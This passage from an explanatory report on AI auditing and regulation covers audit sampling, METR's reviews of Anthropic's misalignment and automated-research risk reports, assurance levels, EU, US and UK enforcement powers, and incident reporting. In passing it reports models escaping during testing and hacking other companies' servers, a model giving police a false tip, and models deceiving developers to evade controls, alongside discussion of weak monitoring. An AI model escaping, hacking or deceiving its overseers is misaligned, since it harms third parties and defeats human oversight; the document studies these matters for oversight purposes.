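An auditor who doubts the records can examine some of them in detail. Suppose Model A's developer holds 10,000 test records and 5% of them are faulty, perhaps because they give the wrong model version or a score that doesn't match the transcript. If the auditor picks n records at random, the chance that all of them are sound is about 0.95ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, the auditor needs

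0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

A sample of 59 is therefore enough. The size of the archive makes little difference unless it is small. The auditor would still need 59 records from an archive of a million, but 51 from an archive of 200. The share of faulty records matters much more. If only 1% were faulty, the auditor would need 299.

A random sample of 59 records with no errors supports the claim that fewer than 5% of all the records are faulty, but not that none are. For some tests, a single error would change the result. Model A passed the water-plant test because graders found no working code in any of its 1,170 trials. If a grader had missed one success, the pass would be wrong, but a random sample of 59 trials would include that one only about 5% of the time. For such a test, the auditor should have people regrade every trial, or at least the doubtful ones picked out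 by a program.

The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from. A developer that ran the test three times and deleted the two bad runs could still hand over an archive in which every record is accurate. The best defence is to compare the archive with records the testers didn't write, such as computing bills. If the bills show about 3,500 attempts and the archive holds 1,170, the auditor should ask what happened to the rest. For the same reason, the auditor should choose the sample and deliberately include some records, such as runs stopped early and results close to a pass mark.

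### Repeating tests

Anyone with an account can repeat some of the tests on the finished product. Suppose Model A's developer reports that the model refused 50 of 1,000 harmless questions about security and biology. An outsider writes another 1,000 questions of the same kind, and the model refuses 80. Chance could produce a gap of about 2 percentage points in either direction, so it probably doesn't explain a gap of 3 points. The outsider's questions may have sounded more suspicious, or the developer may have changed the filter since its test. If neither explains the gap, the published figure is doubtful.

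This check suits System B very well. Its harms come from the finished product, so a customer can send it 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in layout and count how many applicants lose their place on the shortlist. The check works much less well for dangerous capabilities, because outsiders test the public model with its safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on the number of requests can also prevent outsiders from collecting enough data. Outsiders who send hundreds of requests for attack code may lose their accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who test in good faith and follow established practices.

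With deeper access, testers can often get a better answer from fewer attempts. If testers can read the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, they can see that it would give a certain one-word answer 3% of the time without asking it a thousand times and counting. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to the EU Code's terms for appropriate access. Ordinary questioning with minimal information corresponds to "best practice" and might be enough for a minor update. Some view of the model's internal workings, with substantial information about it, corresponds to "the state of the art" and suits a large jump in capability. Full access corresponds to "more innovative" processes, and they suggest it when, for example, the release decision depends on the result.

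Testers of agents also need the software that surrounds the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, which few developers of closed models would willingly hand over.

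### A desk inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that never reach a report, such as an abandoned test or a model that staff use for months before its release. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to the access its own risk assessment teams have. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee.

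METR's role at Anthropic is only partly comparable to a bank examiner's. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories it defined in advance, and it decides which material falls within them. A bank can't edit its examiner's findings or dismiss the examiner.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a harsher version of this criticism, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Similar ties to a client might require an accountant to turn down an audit.

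These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but Gyges goes too far in concluding that the arrangement can't be a meaningful check. METR's reviews have included findings that were surely unwelcome to Anthropic. Reviewers can still provide useful evidence when the company has the power to dismiss them, as long as they can say publicly when they have lost access.

### Four levels of assurance

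A company may describe both a two-week review of documents and a year-long investigation as an independent audit, so readers need a way to tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Access | Present status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and their recommended baseline |
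| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks as a whole | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same with fewer assumptions | Wider and deeper access to systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | Enough to verify what the company would otherwise have to vouch for | Not yet feasible |

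The proposed audits would draw on information about a model's internal workings, its training process, the use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with access increasing at higher levels. An AAL-1 audit of Model A might cover the water-plant test and the output filter. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release and check how engineers use the next, unannounced model. AAL-4 is much harder. To rule out a secret second model with no safeguards, for example, an auditor would probably have to account for nearly all the developer's computing power.

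The scheme is mainly useful because it discourages companies from claiming more than an audit established. It could also mislead, because a higher level means more confidence in the auditor's findings, whether good or bad. A company that an AAL-2 audit found to be dangerous could still advertise that it had reached AAL-2.

### METR's October review

METR's review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report is the fullest published example of an outsider testing a developer's safety case. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. They called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic offered employee-like access.

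Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

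The doubt about detection is the most serious of these criticisms. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. The developer's methods give an all-clear 98% of the time if the risk is low, but also 70% of the time if it is high. After an all-clear, the reader should still think there is about a 7% chance that the risk is high, since

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 0.07.

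If the methods missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the same all-clear would reduce the chance that the risk is high to about 0.6%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how someone can agree with a conclusion and still find the evidence for it inadequate.

An argument that depends on limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. Anthropic released more capable models within three weeks of the review, and METR's agreement doesn't automatically extend to them.

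METR got much more access for its next review, which covered automated research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, this time from the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

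Deeper access didn't remove the uncertainty. In the assessment that accompanied the review, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are but doesn't let them judge the missing evidence for themselves.

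Reviews of one company also can't show how it compares with its rivals. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

### The Illinois audit as a task

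If Model A's developer has to comply with the Illinois audit clause in 2028, it must first find an eligible auditor. Greenberg Traurig reports that the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety, be independent and have no financial conflicts. A large accounting firm may struggle to show the expertise, and a small research group that gets half its income from the developer would struggle to show that it is independent and free of conflicts.

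To judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, the auditor can start by turning the developer's published framework into a list of checkable promises. If the developer promised 500 hours of biological testing, the auditor can compare the testers' invoices with the hours they were logged in to the model. If it promised that a safety committee would approve every release, the auditor can ask for the minutes and check that they are dated before the launch.

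Suppose the framework contains 60 such promises and the developer kept 57. That could count as substantial compliance if the three failures were trivial, such as publishing a summary two days late, but not if they included skipping the retest of a new output filter.

The auditor must also assess internal controls, the procedures that are supposed to keep the company to its promises when no auditor is watching. One test is to pick five occasions when a model missed a pass mark and trace what happened next. If a manager could override the result without telling anyone, the control is weak even if no manager has done so.

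The developer has 30 days to post a high-level summary and a redacted report, and to send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should get the full report. That seems preferable, because an official who has only the redacted version can't judge whether the redactions were justified.

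### The White House accord's auditors

The White House accord, whose signatories have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors, differs from the Illinois law in several ways:

| | Illinois | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may audit | An independent expert without financial conflicts | An independent external auditor |
| Against what | The act, the developer's framework and its internal controls | Internal controls, with standards for them due in January 2027 |
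| Who reviews the result | The public and state officials, in redacted form | A committee of the company's board |
| Can the developer stop? | Not lawfully | Yes |

The accord's deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies have to choose auditors before agreeing on what the auditors will measure. An auditor hired in December could help write good standards in January, but would then be judging the company by rules the auditor had helped write.

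The type of auditor may also vary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with external "auditors or evaluators", so the company's arrangement with METR might be enough. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025, so Anthropic should explain how Accenture meets that condition.

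### Too few auditors, and the wrong people paying them

Few people can both examine a frontier model and judge a company's governance, and many of those who can work for the developers. If each of the six companies that signed the accord wanted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 such people in total. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors in several grades and specialities, forming joint teams from different organisations, and automating routine checks. Joint teams could help fairly soon, for example by pairing accountants, who know how to trace records, with METR's testers. Accreditation would improve quality but could make the shortage worse at first, since some existing auditors might not qualify.

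Keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them is a harder problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that concealed huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a body to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, make people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

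A field experiment in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) provides the best evidence for changing who pays auditors. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

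A levy on AI developers could finance a similar fund. But the effect might be smaller, because an inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring again, while two honest auditors can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Random assignment would also be difficult with only a handful of auditors.

### Secrets and paperwork

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can work out a model's approximate size from the word probabilities it returns, that details of its filters could help attackers, and that an auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality, or using AI to summarise it. With an AI summary, the auditor would have to check that the summarising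 model was reliable and that the developer hadn't influenced it.

Confidentiality can let an auditor see sensitive material, but the public still can't check what was withheld. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to avoid helping competitors, a reason many people worried about safety would accept. But readers have only Anthropic's word that it redacted nothing merely because it was embarrassing. A regulator or arbitrator who could read the full text and rule on disputed passages would be a better judge than either side.

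Even an expert, independent auditor may only check paperwork, especially if the developer commits to little in its framework. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and compare the company's practices with both its own policies and the best in the industry. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each audit, and the audit to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions fails. Model A's audit would then lapse when the developer replaced the output filter, and the auditor would have to rerun the water-plant test before the developer could cite the audit again.

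## What regulators can do when the evidence falls short

If an auditor finds that Model A's developer ran the water-plant test three times and deleted the two bad runs, the auditor can report it. A regulator with legal powers can demand the computing bills and the surviving logs. If those records don't settle the matter, the regulator can test the model itself, order a correction, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer. Regulators tend to take these steps in roughly that order because the later ones burden both sides more.

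Few regulators have all of these powers. The EU has them for general-purpose models. In the US, state attorneys general can sue for fairly small penalties, and the UK's AI Security Institute can only ask developers to cooperate.

### From a request to a withdrawal

Three articles of the AI Act give the EU escalating powers over providers of general-purpose models, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under Article 91, the Commission's AI Office can require technical documentation, model reports and other compliance records. For the water-plant test, it might ask for the test plan, all the transcripts and a record of which version the testers used.

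If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a request for access must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards.

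The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to cover the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and anything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did, so the provider can't collect the test prompts and train on them. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the people who know frontier models best. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

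Suppose the AI Office sends Model A 300 new disguised requests and gets working attack code from six. The developer had claimed that such requests succeed less than 0.26% of the time. If that were true, fewer than one in 6,000 such tests would produce six or more successes. The developer would have to explain whether the claim was wrong, the model has changed, or the officials' requests were harder to resist than its own.

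Article 93 then allows the Commission to require the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, on first examination, the provider seems to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep the model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. These orders work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but they can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

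### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is equal to 15% of turnover for a provider with a turnover of €100 million.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine whether a provider breaks the AI Act's rules, gives misleading information, ignores an order or refuses access to its model. The Commission must show intent or negligence and take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

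How well the threat works depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose the provider with €50 billion in annual turnover would earn an extra €200 million by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready. With a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is €150 million, so a company that cared only about money would release early. It would wait only if the chance exceeded about 13%. Withdrawing the model could cost more than a moderate fine. If the EU supplied a fifth of the provider's turnover and all of it depended on the model, each month off the market would lose it about €830 million in sales.

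### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) gives 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because the press was already reporting the requests on 26 August.

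The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests concerned copyright, and only some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked them how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

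The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an inquiry into the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Euronews reported no finding that either company had broken the Act, and their answers aren't public.

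Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the AI Office lacks resolve. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms, but didn't fine it until December 2025.

The October inquiry also raised a legal problem, because the models escaped during testing and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

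Scannell's reading fits the exemption better, since an escaped model is not one that its developer has put on sale. But the AI Office may not need to win that argument, because both companies already sell other models in the EU and the office can ask how they secure and monitor those. The dispute would matter much more if the office tried to fine a company for the escape itself.

The size of the enforcement team also limits what regulators can do. Stan's July report put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported an additional 38 people for the AI Office. The two figures may count different groups. METR has six people working inside Anthropic alone, and at that ratio 36 people could cover six companies. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise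 general-purpose models.

National authorities will do most of the enforcing of the rules for high-risk systems such as System B, and many were late in preparing. The deadline for telling the Commission which body would be their single point of contact was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business daily Yicai.

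### Attorneys general in three US states

State attorneys general enforce the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois by suing in civil court. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The maximum in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). People harmed by a model can't sue under the Illinois act, though they may have claims under other laws.

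Model A's developer has annual revenue of $2 billion, so a $1 million penalty equals about four and a half hours' revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to about $60 million. The state penalties could add up if a court found many separate violations, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and force the developer to hand over documents. But none of the three laws lets the state test a model or block its release.

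New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect, and no penalty under California's appears to have become public. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has moved faster under its general powers. It confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. In October it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, citing California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. General laws can therefore be used to make companies hand over evidence even when they aren't required to run tests, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

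### Britain's institute without powers

The UK's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in most of the leading models, but only because their developers gave it access. It can't compel access, demand documents or delay a release. Other British regulators have compulsory powers within their own fields. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office can demand information from System B's provider about its use of personal data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

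In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It wants the government to fill the gaps it identified, which include:

- statutory powers for access to models
- independent checks on safety claims
- controls on models that companies use internally before release
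- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory incident reporting
- a power to restrict or halt deployment

The Committee also suggests a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and has asked for evidence on a global safety convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. It recognises the difficulty that American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models. A British regulator could probably bar such a company from selling in the UK, but would struggle to inspect a laboratory in California.

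The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not passed a law to do so. Ministers have generally preferred to let existing regulators oversee AI where people use it. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". Governments normally answer select committees within two months, so a reply is due in January.

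### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody tested for, which a developer's test file can't contain. Most of the new laws set deadlines for submitting these reports.

| Rules | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code, for the most capable models | 15 days for serious harm to health or rights | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
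| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (from 2027) and Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

These deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report an incident late and still meet the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police took two months to detect and report. A short deadline does little unless the law also requires the company to monitor for incidents.

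The definitions also leave gaps. In Illinois, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that broke out of a test and stole from another company's servers might not meet either definition. Illinois partly makes up for these gaps by requiring large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

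The EU's definition is wider in that, for high-risk systems, a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If System B's provider discovered in 2028 that the tool was unlawfully rejecting women, it would have to report this even if nobody had been injured.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

Perhaps only someone at Model A's developer knows about the two deleted test runs. People who work with AI providers can report violations to the AI Office through a confidential online tool. Illinois forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report violations or a substantial danger to the public. Large developers there must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

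Latham & Watkins points out that the Illinois protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The engineer who ran the water-plant test would probably qualify. A colleague in billing who noticed that computing costs were three times the expected amount might not, although an investigator would want that evidence most.

Members of the public can complain to the AI Office about the systems it supervises, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The shoe shop from earlier could use that channel if Model A's developer withheld technical information the shop was entitled to. If such a complaint leads to proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine,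 it must let the company that complained give its views before deciding to close the proceedings.

Business customers are well placed to notice problems because they may send a model thousands of similar requests and see when its behaviour changes. However, they depend on the supplier and may not want to annoy it. Rejected job applicants have less to lose but, as in New York City, rarely know that a tool ranked them.

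### The argument over mandates

Supporters of compulsory testing object that developers currently assess their own systems. There is good evidence for this complaint. METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's argument about misalignment but judged the argument inadequate for ruling out the danger, and the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. Access to models has also depended on each company's willingness to provide it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, before the EU's powers began OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide access to Claude Mythos. IAPP also wrote that Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

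Voluntary arrangements have produced much of the best public evidence about frontier models, including the British institute's jailbreaks and METR's reviews. That evidence comes only from companies that agreed to provide it, so it can't show how unwilling companies behave.

Another complaint is that governments learn of incidents late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. But Commission officials told Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that both companies had informed them of their incidents before making them public. If so, the breach is a poor example of late disclosure. It also doesn't clearly show that voluntary disclosure works, because the Act had for almost a year required providers of the most capable models to report serious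 incidents.

Opponents' objection to the cost is weak for the largest developers. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply with California's and New York's laws to need only modest changes to meet most of Illinois's requirements, apart from the audit. Even the $1.9 million laboratory trial would cost a developer with annual revenue of $500 million less than 0.4% of that revenue. Delay may cost more than the tests, because a competitor can release a model while a careful developer waits for its results.

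The cost is much more serious for a small company. If testing System B properly costs €100,000, a provider with €2 million in annual revenue would spend 5% of it, and one with €200 million would spend 0.05%. Evidence from the EU's data protection law gives opponents some support. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. But that law applied to almost every app, while the US frontier laws reserve their heavier duties for companies with revenues above $500 million.

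Some opponents also fear that foreign developers will withhold their best models from countries with strict rules. Meta kept some of its models from the EU in 2024, and Apple's AI features reached iPhones there about five months after American ones. But both companies blamed other EU laws, not testing duties, and most leading developers have signed the EU's Code instead of leaving. Britain is a smaller market, so a threat to leave would be more credible there. Avoiding mandates doesn't guarantee access either. Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to Fable 5 in June, when American export controls took it offline.

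Much evidence supports the charge that rules age quickly. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators have since postponed the Act's high-risk duties, Colorado has replaced its law before it applied, and lawyers are disputing whether the Act covers an escape that its drafters didn't foresee. Waiting is also risky, because Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and serious as models improve. These examples are mainly a reason to avoid writing particular tests and dates into a statute. A power to demand documents or access to a model ages much more slowly, since officials can use it for risks nobody had thought of when the law passed.

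Developers of open models worry about rules designed for closed ones. They can't monitor users or recall copies, so a law requiring either would in effect ban open release. The EU's computing threshold has no exemption for small developers, and more of them will cross it as computing gets cheaper. The Commission could reduce the burden on them by raising the threshold or by running the most expensive tests itself.
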